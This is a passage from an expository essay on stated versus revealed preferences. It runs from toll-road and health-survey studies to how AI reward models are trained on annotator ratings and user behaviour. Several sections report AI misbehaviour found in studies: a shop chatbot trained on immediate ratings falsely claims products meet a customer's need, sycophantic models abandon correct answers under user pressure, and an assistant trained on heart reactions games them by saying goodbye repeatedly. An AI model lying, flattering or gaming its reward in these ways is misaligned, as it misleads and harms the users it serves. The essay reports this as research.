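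This approach depends on whether respondents believe they will have to pay, as well as whether they believe their answers will influence the decision. Someone who wants the railway and expects other taxpayers to fund it has a reason to exaggerate. Researchers also can't honestly tell respondents that they will influence a decision officials have already made.

### Tying questions to a real trip

For surveys about travel time, David Hensher suggested building each question around a trip the respondent has made, so that people would remember the appointments and deadlines that affected the real decision. *Hypothetical bias, choice experiments and willingness to pay* describes the approach as promising for closing the gap between stated and revealed values.

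Hultkrantz and Savsin tested whether tying survey questions to a trip the respondent has made changes the answers. They asked 300 Swedish students to consider a long train or coach trip and say whether they would accept 15 minutes more travel for a ticket 15 kronor cheaper. In one session, the students instead said whether they would pay 15 kronor more to save 15 minutes. About half of the students first answered questions about their latest long trip and then imagined making that trip again. These students put a significantly lower value on their time than the others.

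There was no real trip to compare the answers with, so the experiment doesn't show which version was more accurate. But if the ordinary question already understated the value of time, as the researchers' earlier experiment suggested, the reference to a real trip made the error worse. One possible reason is that asking beforehand what the ticket had cost made students think more about money than about their schedules.

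### One model for both kinds of data

Joint estimation starts from the idea that survey answers and real choices may reflect the same trade-offs even if people are more careless, or readier to say yes, in one setting than in the other. For a toll lane, the model has two equations:

survey: utility difference = survey constant + (cost weight × toll) + (time weight × minutes saved)

road: utility difference = road constant + s × [(cost weight × toll) + (time weight × minutes saved)]

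The two weights are the same in both equations. The number s is the scale of real choices relative to survey answers, and each source has its own constant.

In an invented example, a survey gives a cost weight of −0.5 per dollar, a time weight of 0.1 per minute saved and a constant of 1. An hour is therefore worth $12. On the road, the toll rises with congestion, so drivers only ever face two offers:

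| Offer on the road | Cost and time parts, with survey weights | Survey predicts | Drivers who pay | Utility difference this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to save 10 minutes | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 82% | 38% | −0.5 |
| $2 to save 20 minutes | −1 + 2 = 1 | 88% | 48% | −0.1 |

The survey greatly overstates how many drivers will pay. The road data alone can't separate cost from time, because each extra dollar always comes with ten extra minutes saved. They fit an hour worth $12 or $18 equally well. Combining the sources gives two equations:

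road constant + 0.5 × s = −0.5

road constant + 1 × s = −0.1

The solution is s = 0.8 and a road constant of −0.9. The operator can use these to forecast demand for an offer that no driver has seen, such as $3 to save 10 minutes. The cost and time parts add up to −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the utility difference is −0.9 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −1.3. The forecast is that about 21% of drivers will pay, whereas the survey alone would have predicted 62%.

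When the two are combined, the survey supplies the variation between options and behaviour supplies the level of demand. This fits a study of beach visits described by Haghani and colleagues, in which survey data gave reliable estimates of how strongly people responded to changes and how much they gained from access to the beach, but the wrong number of trips.

### Testing whether the weights agree

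Joint estimation is justified only if one set of weights is a constant multiple of the other. To test this, researchers fit a separate model to each source and a joint model to both, then compare how well the joint model and the separate models fit the choices. They usually measure fit by the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the choices people made.

Suppose the separate models have log-likelihoods of −420 and −310, a total of −730. The joint model can't exceed that total, because it has one fewer number to adjust. If it reaches −731, the test statistic is twice the difference, or 2. With two shared weights, the threshold at the 5% level is 3.84, so the data are compatible with a single set of weights. If the joint model reaches only −735, the statistic is 10 and the test rejects a single set of weights.

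The doctors' prescriptions for alcoholism drugs agreed with their survey answers in this sense, and behaviour also agreed with survey answers in some of the earliest comparisons in environmental economics. The toll-road data from State Route 91 look different, because the survey and road estimates differed much more in the time weight than in the cost weight, and no single value of s can produce both differences.

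When the test rejects equal weights, researchers can let the conflicting weights differ between the sources and keep the rest the same. They then have two values of time and must choose between them on grounds other than statistics. If they force all the weights to be equal, the result is a compromise closer to the source with more informative data. The estimated value of a new road would then depend partly on how many people answered the survey, which it should not.

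Passing the test is not always reassuring either, since small samples often pass because they can't detect a difference. In the invented example, the road data fit any exchange rate, so they could never contradict the survey's $12. Researchers most need a survey when behaviour varies too little to separate the effects of cost and time, but that is also when behavioural data are least able to reveal an error in the survey's exchange rate.

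### Using answers to sort people

In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) use survey answers to find out what kind of person each respondent is, and estimate the effect from behaviour. Their method doesn't require the stated and revealed weights to agree.

Their application is about whether poor health makes older people stop working. Comparing sick people with healthy people is misleading if those who fall ill were already less attached to their jobs. In an invented example, 100 "keen" people say they will almost certainly be working in two years, and 100 "reluctant" people say they might not be.

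| | Keen people out of work | Reluctant people out of work | Simple average | Average with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell ill | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 44% | 35% |
| Stayed well | 9 of 90 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 18% | 20% |

The simple comparison suggests that illness raises the chance of being out of work by 26 percentage points. Part of this difference arises because most of the people who fell ill were reluctant workers. Reluctant workers and the rest each make up half of the whole population, and weighting them equally reduces the estimated effect to 15 points. Both groups could have exaggerated wildly in the survey without changing this result, as long as their answers could still be used to tell the groups apart.

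The method makes three assumptions:

- The traits that influence both health and the decision to work also determine the survey answers, and nothing else links health to the decision.
- People with different traits give different answers. This would fail if reluctant workers were embarrassed and answered like keen ones.
- Every pattern of answers occurs among both the sick and the healthy, so that there is always someone to compare.

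Survey answers and data on behaviour often come from different people. In the example, researchers would then know that 22 of the 50 sick people were out of work and that 10 of the 50 were keen, but not how many of the 22 were keen. The reweighted average would be 27.5% if none of them were, and 65% if all 10 keen people were out of work. The true figure of 35% lies between these bounds. Assuming that keen people are no more likely to be out of work than reluctant ones lowers the upper bound to 44%. Méango and colleagues derive the general formula for such bounds and a way to measure their statistical uncertainty.

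The data come from the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that interviews the same people every two years. In 2016, some participants under 65 estimated their chances of working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. The 2018 interviews recorded their actual health and employment. The table shows the estimated effect of poor health on the chance of being out of work, in percentage points.

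| Age in 2016 | Stated | Revealed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65 | 24.2 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| 50–59 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 16.3 |
| 60–65 | 24.9 | 10.8 | 11.6 |

People, especially those near retirement, expected poor health to affect their work much more than it did. Using their answers to account for differences between people only slightly changed the effect estimated from their behaviour. The paper concludes that hypothetical bias mattered more here than differences between those who fell ill and those who did not.

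That conclusion depends on the first assumption, which the data can't confirm. People who later reported poor health had given themselves a 5 to 7 point lower chance of working in every scenario, which is some evidence that the answers captured relevant differences. But people who lose their jobs may describe their health as worse, which would make illness seem more damaging than it is. The combined estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22 points from a sample of 879 people.

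When the researchers ignored the links between individuals and treated the data as two separate samples, the interval was about 4 to 23 points. Losing the links therefore reduced precision only slightly in this case.

### Learning one reward from several kinds of feedback

Machine-learning researchers use a similar joint model to teach robots. A person might demonstrate a task, compare two attempts, or stop the robot when it goes wrong. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, treat each of these as a choice guided by the same reward:

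P(choice) = exp(b × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(b × reward) over all the options

The options depend on the kind of feedback:

- **Demonstration:** the possible actions at each step, judged by the total reward they lead to.
- **Comparison:** the two attempts.
- **Stop:** the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot.

The rationality coefficient, b, has the same role as scale in a choice model, so choices are less random when b is higher. Someone who struggles with a joystick may give poor demonstrations but sensible comparisons, so each kind of feedback needs its own b. Earlier work often set b to 1 or used one fixed value for all feedback.

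Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong b in simulations where a robot crossed a grid and its reward depended on the colours of the squares it crossed. They gave the robot five pieces of feedback, let it infer the reward, and calculated how much true reward it lost by acting on that inference. When the simulated person made many mistakes, assuming b = 1 led to much larger losses than estimating b from data. Setting b too low did far less harm than setting it too high.

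A simple case explains the asymmetry. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by one unit of reward or worse by one unit. A is better, but the person picks B by mistake. The odds that the robot now gives to B being better are exp(b) to 1:

| Assumed b | Odds that B is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 |

If b is high, the robot treats a mistaken choice as almost conclusive evidence of what the person prefers. Lowering b makes it learn more slowly from good choices, but still in the right direction.

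The value of b also affects which feedback is worth requesting. The robot learned more from demonstrations than from comparisons when people made few mistakes, because each demonstration is a choice among many possible actions. Comparisons were more informative when people made many mistakes. In a small test with seven people and deliberately slippery controls, estimating b improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating b helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request.

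In the simulations, estimating b helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about the results of their actions. Optimism changes which actions look best, and a different scale can't reverse that, just as no single scale could reconcile the two sets of toll-road weights.

To estimate b, the researchers also needed to know what participants were trying to achieve, so they gave them a goal, collected their feedback, and measured how often it matched the goal. They acknowledge that this may be difficult outside an experiment, where the person's goal is what the robot is meant to learn.

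## Do the comparisons used to train AI measure what people want?

Ghosal and colleagues assigned people's goals themselves, but developers who pay annotators to compare answers rarely know what the annotators want. The best test of the annotators' labels would copy the toll-road studies by asking people to compare answers, then observing which answers the same people use when something depends on the choice. Most recent studies carry out only parts of this test, for example by asking annotators the same question twice or by collecting ratings before and after people learn the consequences of an answer.

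### Asking the same annotator twice

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences at all before they decide how to combine them. They start from Converse's finding in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They sort annotators' responses into four types and suggest how to treat each one:

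| Type | What happens | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever seems relevant | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The task fails, for example because the annotator misreads it | Fix the task or screen annotators |
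| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it and allow for differences between people |

Researchers looked for inconsistency in two datasets in which the same people scored very similar items on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored AI answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. One person's scores for two similar items counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

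In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

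These figures don't mean that most annotations are non-attitudes, because the 44 cases include only scores that had already changed a lot. The classification also depends partly on the subject, which helps explain why the non-attitudes were mostly about trivial content. For example, a changed score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because people have little reason to have a preference about greetings.

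The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, the prompts meant the same thing in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, but in 7.9% of cases annotators rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

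Choice models allow for random inconsistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a weak preference can make sense, such as when an annotator picks A over B three times out of four. But random errors should cancel out across many annotators, and in PluriHarms they did not. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

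An invented example shows how this can happen. Five annotators score a prompt, and a score above 50 counts as harmful:

- Three consistent annotators give 80, 60 and 40.
- Two inconsistent annotators give 45 and 20.

Only two of the five annotators call the prompt harmful, so the majority verdict is "not harmful". Without the inconsistent annotators, two of the remaining three call it harmful, and the verdict becomes "harmful". If the consistent annotators are right, a reward model trained on the first verdict would learn to be too permissive.

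Part of the 18.6% may come simply from having fewer scores, because removing anyone will change some close verdicts when few people score each prompt. Removing the less consistent half of annotators would raise the average by only about half of the 13.2 points that the paper's abstract presents as the effect of filtering, because the more consistent half already counts towards the average. Someone who gives nearly every prompt more than 90 will look consistent whatever the prompts contain, which could partly explain why consistent annotators seem stricter.

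Inattention doesn't fully explain the results, since the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Screening annotators by demographic, ideological or psychological traits wouldn't help either, because those traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Nobody has shown that filtering by consistency produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave the question open. Consistency tests also miss annotators who misunderstand a criterion in the same way every time, such as by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

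Researchers who value health states can't tell which of two conflicting answers is right either. But an annotator could use an AI response and then judge it again, whereas nobody can try out ten years of severe pain for a survey.

The doubts also don't apply equally to all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators' judgments of clear differences in quality are probably valid. They are concerned about questions of values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or appropriate for someone in distress. Both of their datasets also contain scores rather than choices between two answers, and someone who scores the same greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may still reliably pick it over a ruder one when they see both together.

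### Written instructions against choices

Developers could instead ask people to describe what they want. To test how well this works, Ellis and Huang had an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5, make decisions for 267 American adults.

1. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times.
2. With those choices still available to look at, they wrote a prompt telling the agent how to choose for them.
3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their choices or their prompt.
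4. They made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with the agents' predictions.

Each person's bonus depended on one lottery, chosen at random from their own new choices and the agents' choices, so people had a financial reason to choose carefully and write a good prompt.

| What the predictions used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
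| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent was right 74% of the time with the person's choices and 71% with the prompt, a gap of less than half a choice out of 13. But it was right 65% of the time with no information about the person, so the choices added nine points and the prompt only six. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions, but not if they came from the easy ones, probably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

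The AI-written prompts did significantly better than the human ones, so words can convey most of the information in the choices. People found it hard to write such prompts. Theirs averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

Some preferences are harder to describe than others. With invented prizes, one type of question works like this:

- Would you rather have $6 for certain or an 80% chance of $8?
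- Would you rather have a 25% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $8?

Every chance in the second question is a quarter of what it was in the first. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, people who take the $6 in one question should take it in the other, but many switch. Someone who writes "play it safe" has described her first choice but perhaps not her second. For each additional pattern of this kind in a person's early choices, predictions from the prompt became 4.1 points less accurate, and predictions from choices became 2.6 points less accurate.

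People didn't know which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46%, prompts worked better for 28%, and the method made no difference for the rest. Among those for whom it mattered, 56% gave the agent the more useful information, which is not significantly better than chance. The main results were similar with another model, GPT-5.4, but when the models had both kinds of information and the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

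The closest economic result comes from the Dutch flu vaccination surveys, in which people's vaccination status the year before was one of the best predictors of what they would choose. Past choices predict similar future choices well, and Ellis and Huang deliberately made the new lotteries similar to the earlier ones. Two of them repeated earlier questions with prizes ten times as large. A prompt might do better when the new decisions are less like the old ones.

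The experiment resembles studies of hypothetical bias less closely, because money depended on the prompts as well as on the choices. The gap therefore measures how well people express themselves rather than how truthful they are when nothing is at stake. The experiment is good evidence that choices with real stakes convey preferences better than written statements do. It does not show whether records of AI use are better than annotators' comparisons, because those comparisons are also choices, though without real stakes.

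### The reasons people give

People may also misjudge which features of a situation matter to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 professionals pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them answer. Each person made 15 comparisons. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four features by importance.

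Urgency came first in the rankings, but on average it had no relation to the choices. Effort had by far the strongest. The researchers then tested three rules for predicting which email a person would pick:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
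| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of asking users, but their evidence is thin. The rule based on choices got only 27 more of the 750 comparisons right than the one based on rankings, and its weights came from the same comparisons it was predicting. Users also ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at averages of 2.06 and 2.18 out of four, yet the rule based on rankings gave urgency a third more weight than effort.

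The "behaviour" was also hypothetical, since nobody had a real email to answer or had to send what the AI wrote. In economic terms, the study compares an opinion survey with a choice experiment. Both measure stated preferences, so the study can only show that two kinds of answer disagree. In the similar-looking Dutch case, patients said they would choose a high-quality hospital but mostly went to a nearby one. Those patients were really having operations, so their choices could show that the survey was wrong.

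### Judging an answer before its consequences

Annotators normally rate an answer as soon as they have read it, but the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with chatbots that advised customers of an imaginary shop. They trained one on feedback given at the end of the conversation and another on feedback given after the customer had learned how the purchase turned out. During training, an AI model played the customers and gave the feedback.

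In simulations, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while the real benefit to customers fell. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of those available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained on feedback given in hindsight answered truthfully.

The researchers then had 200 people play the customers. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could keep or return it. Everyone also gave a second rating.

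The measure of real benefit depends on what a person buys. If the cheapest suitable television costs $600, buying it scores 1, and buying another suitable model for $800 scores 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable model scores −1.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
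| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have found the two chatbots almost equally good. The first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with the real benefit.

Some invented ratings illustrate why immediate feedback encourages false claims. Suppose a customer gives a 5 if she expects the television to suit her, a 3 if the chatbot says that nothing suitable is available, and a 1 if she finds out that she bought the wrong one.

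| What the chatbot tells her | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| "This one has 8K" (false) | 5 | 1 |
| "None of these has 8K" (true) | 3 | 3 |

Lying gets a chatbot better feedback when people judge it immediately, but worse feedback when they judge it after seeing the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback discourages lying even if the outcomes come from a simulation that is sometimes wrong. The simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making claims that sound better.

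The human study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the participants were told what to want. They learned about the consequences of a purchase but did not have to live with the product, so their second ratings were better informed but still hypothetical.

The customers resemble the drivers who overestimate how much time an express lane saves, a mistake that toll records don't reveal. Sales data would have misled the developer just as the first ratings did, because customers who believed the chatbot bought the wrong television. But an express lane isn't repeatedly adjusted to seem faster, whereas developers who train a chatbot on immediate ratings reward it for whatever raises customers' expectations, so the errors can grow as training continues.

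Writers who use AI also have to judge a text before they know its effects. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving an opinion, edited an AI version of it until they were satisfied, and said which they would rather use. They chose the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. About half the time, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own text. This comparison is more informative than the usual choice between two AI answers because it included the option of doing without AI. But the writers chose before any reader had reacted, and the paper is mainly about how AI-assisted text distorts readers' perceptions of the writer.

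### Do people prefer to be flattered?

AI researchers use the word *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. If people rate flattering answers more highly, training on their ratings will produce more flattery.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. People who got support rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

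Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the two chatbots in a preprint of the same name. The flattering chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Neither could judge a case on its merits. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer support to condemnation, but it did not test whether they prefer flattery to balanced advice.

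Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a milder comparison. They told the same model to put accuracy before agreement, to flatter gently or to flatter strongly, and also tested it with no added instructions. When a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer on a factual test, the version told to prioritise accuracy ended up right 82% of the time, the normal version 60% and the strongly flattering one 9%.

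Two hundred people then talked to one of the versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version lower than the normal one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Yet when an earlier international survey asked people what they want from AI, they mentioned truthfulness more than any other value.

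The accuracy figures come from factual questions and the ratings from debates without a correct answer, so they don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. People may also have found the accurate version cold, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. In a second study, 198 other people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were of about the same quality whichever version they used.

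Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the normal one, perhaps because the normal one already agreed with users so often. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that ratings of quality rose as answers went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell as the answers became openly flattering.

All these ratings are stated preferences, and so is an intention to use a chatbot again. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, came closer to measuring a revealed preference. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and discussed most of them with a chatbot first. In some conversations the chatbot had an ordinary style, and in others it was instructed to make people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. After each conversation,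 people said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers carried out one of these requests for 1% of participants.

People found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also less likely to ask for it again, although the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10). The ordinary chatbot also favored what people were already inclined to do, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting that choice. But its advice still made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, so someone who approves of a mildly flattering adviser isn't necessarily making a mistake.

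| Study | Comparison | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemnation or support | Support |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy first or normal behaviour | Normal behaviour |
| Naveed and Fain | Normal behaviour or added flattery | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary style or added flattery | Ordinary style |

People seem to want some support, but not as much as possible. A result in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) fits this less well. In that study, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The purpose of the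 conversation may explain the difference, since people with money to invest have more use for good advice than people who want company.

Stakes may matter too, as they did in Brno, where students valued their time more highly when they might really have to wait. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice substantially less often when money depended on their answers. The chatbot study is only partly like the one in Brno. A student in Brno knew that one of her choices would decide when she went home. In the chatbot study, hardly any requests for a chatbot had an effect, and the few that did affected only a conversation of about three minutes.

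The drivers in Los Angeles are a closer comparison, because their urgency could be mistaken for a very high value of time. Similarly, training a reward model on users' approval will mix the pleasure of hearing "you were right" into its measure of an answer's quality. But the late drivers needed to arrive on time and usually did, whereas the people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues came away pleased with the advice but less willing to make up with the person they had argued with.

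## What does the behaviour of AI users reveal about what they want?

People usually rate an answer before they have used it, so what they do next may be more informative than the rating. A programmer may keep the code an assistant wrote or delete it an hour later, and someone who got bad advice may never come back. Companies that run AI products can record such behaviour from millions of people, and several now train models on it.

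### What developers record

| Signal | Product | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down | ChatGPT, Claude, Meta's chatbots | The user liked the tone |
| Reacting with a heart | Meta AI | The user is saying goodbye |
| Sending another message within ten minutes | Meta's AI characters | The first answer didn't help |
| Accepting a suggested edit | Cursor's code editor | Fixing it was quicker than starting again |
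| Leaving an AI's edit in the code | Cursor's code editor | Nobody has checked it yet |
| Coming back the next day, week or month | ChatGPT | Habit, or an employer's choice of software |

Only some of these are revealed preferences, since clicking a heart commits the user to nothing. The same behaviour can mean opposite things in different products. Meta counts a follow-up message as a sign that its characters are engaging, whereas Cursor checks whether a follow-up message expresses dissatisfaction.

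*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried five user signals but found them noisy even after heavy filtering. It used only further messages and thumbs-ups, and only to help select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers by how engaging they were. Meta then tested each new model on real users for a week. Seven of the eight models it released increased engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users engaged with them. Meta therefore trained mainly on stated preferences and used behaviour to judge the result.

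Other companies disclose less. When someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for, and that it also looks at whether they return.

### Two products trained on live data

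Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. One of its models, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept and reject, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it again. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a comparison on live users. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error. But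 programmers have good reason to remove bad code, so the rise in edits kept is better evidence of a real improvement than a rise in thumbs-ups would be.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general assistant on heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which one in ten had one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the assistant went to randomly chosen users:

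| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But people often give a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even to a user who typed gibberish. A 28% rise in hearts is therefore weaker evidence of a better product than Cursor's much smaller gains.

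### Why more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why a platform that wants to please its users can make them worse off by giving them more of what they consume. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips and the host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

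In their model, a person has an impulsive side, which always wants the next item if it looks tempting, and a reflective side, which weighs costs and benefits. The person looks through a feed one item at a time:

1. While the person is interested, each item has an average value of v. The time it takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere, so the net gain is v − W.
2. After each item, the person remains interested with probability q. Interest therefore lasts for 1 / (1 − q) items on average.
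3. Once interest has gone, further items have no value but still cost W each.
4. After each item, there is a probability p that impulse carries the person on to the next one before the reflective side can stop. This adds p / (1 − p) unwanted items on average.
5. The reflective side decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the whole visit is worth it on average.

Adding the two parts of the visit gives:

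items per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The platform can measure the length of the visit but not the benefit. In this invented example, v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Slightly compulsive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
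| Very compulsive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more compulsive | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Users who view 19 items per visit may be nearly twice as well off as before, or they may gain almost nothing. In the last row, visiting would leave people worse off than staying away, so they stop coming. If a platform kept making its content more compulsive, use would rise steadily until its heaviest users suddenly quit.

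Compulsive content isn't always bad in this model, because it may also be more enjoyable. If raising p to 0.5 also raised the value of each item from 2 to 2.2, the net benefit would be 12 − 1 = 11, up from the original 10. The effect depends on the content available, which the platform can't work out from the length of visits.

Under the model, return visits should be a better measure than time spent, because a person's reflective side decides whether to come back. This supports OpenAI's stated approach, as long as people judge correctly what they got from their last visit. The model also relies on the assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, which someone who enjoyed spending the evening on silly videos might dispute.

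### A feed ranked by what people say they want

If users' behaviour can mislead a platform, the platform could instead ask them what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined this on Twitter, now called X, whose algorithm ranked the feed by predicting actions such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users read both sets in a random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

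The table compares the engagement-ranked tweets with the latest ones. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
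| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. But they said they liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and its political tweets less.

The researchers then built a third feed from each person's roughly 20 tweets, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many on Republicans. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement-ranked one.

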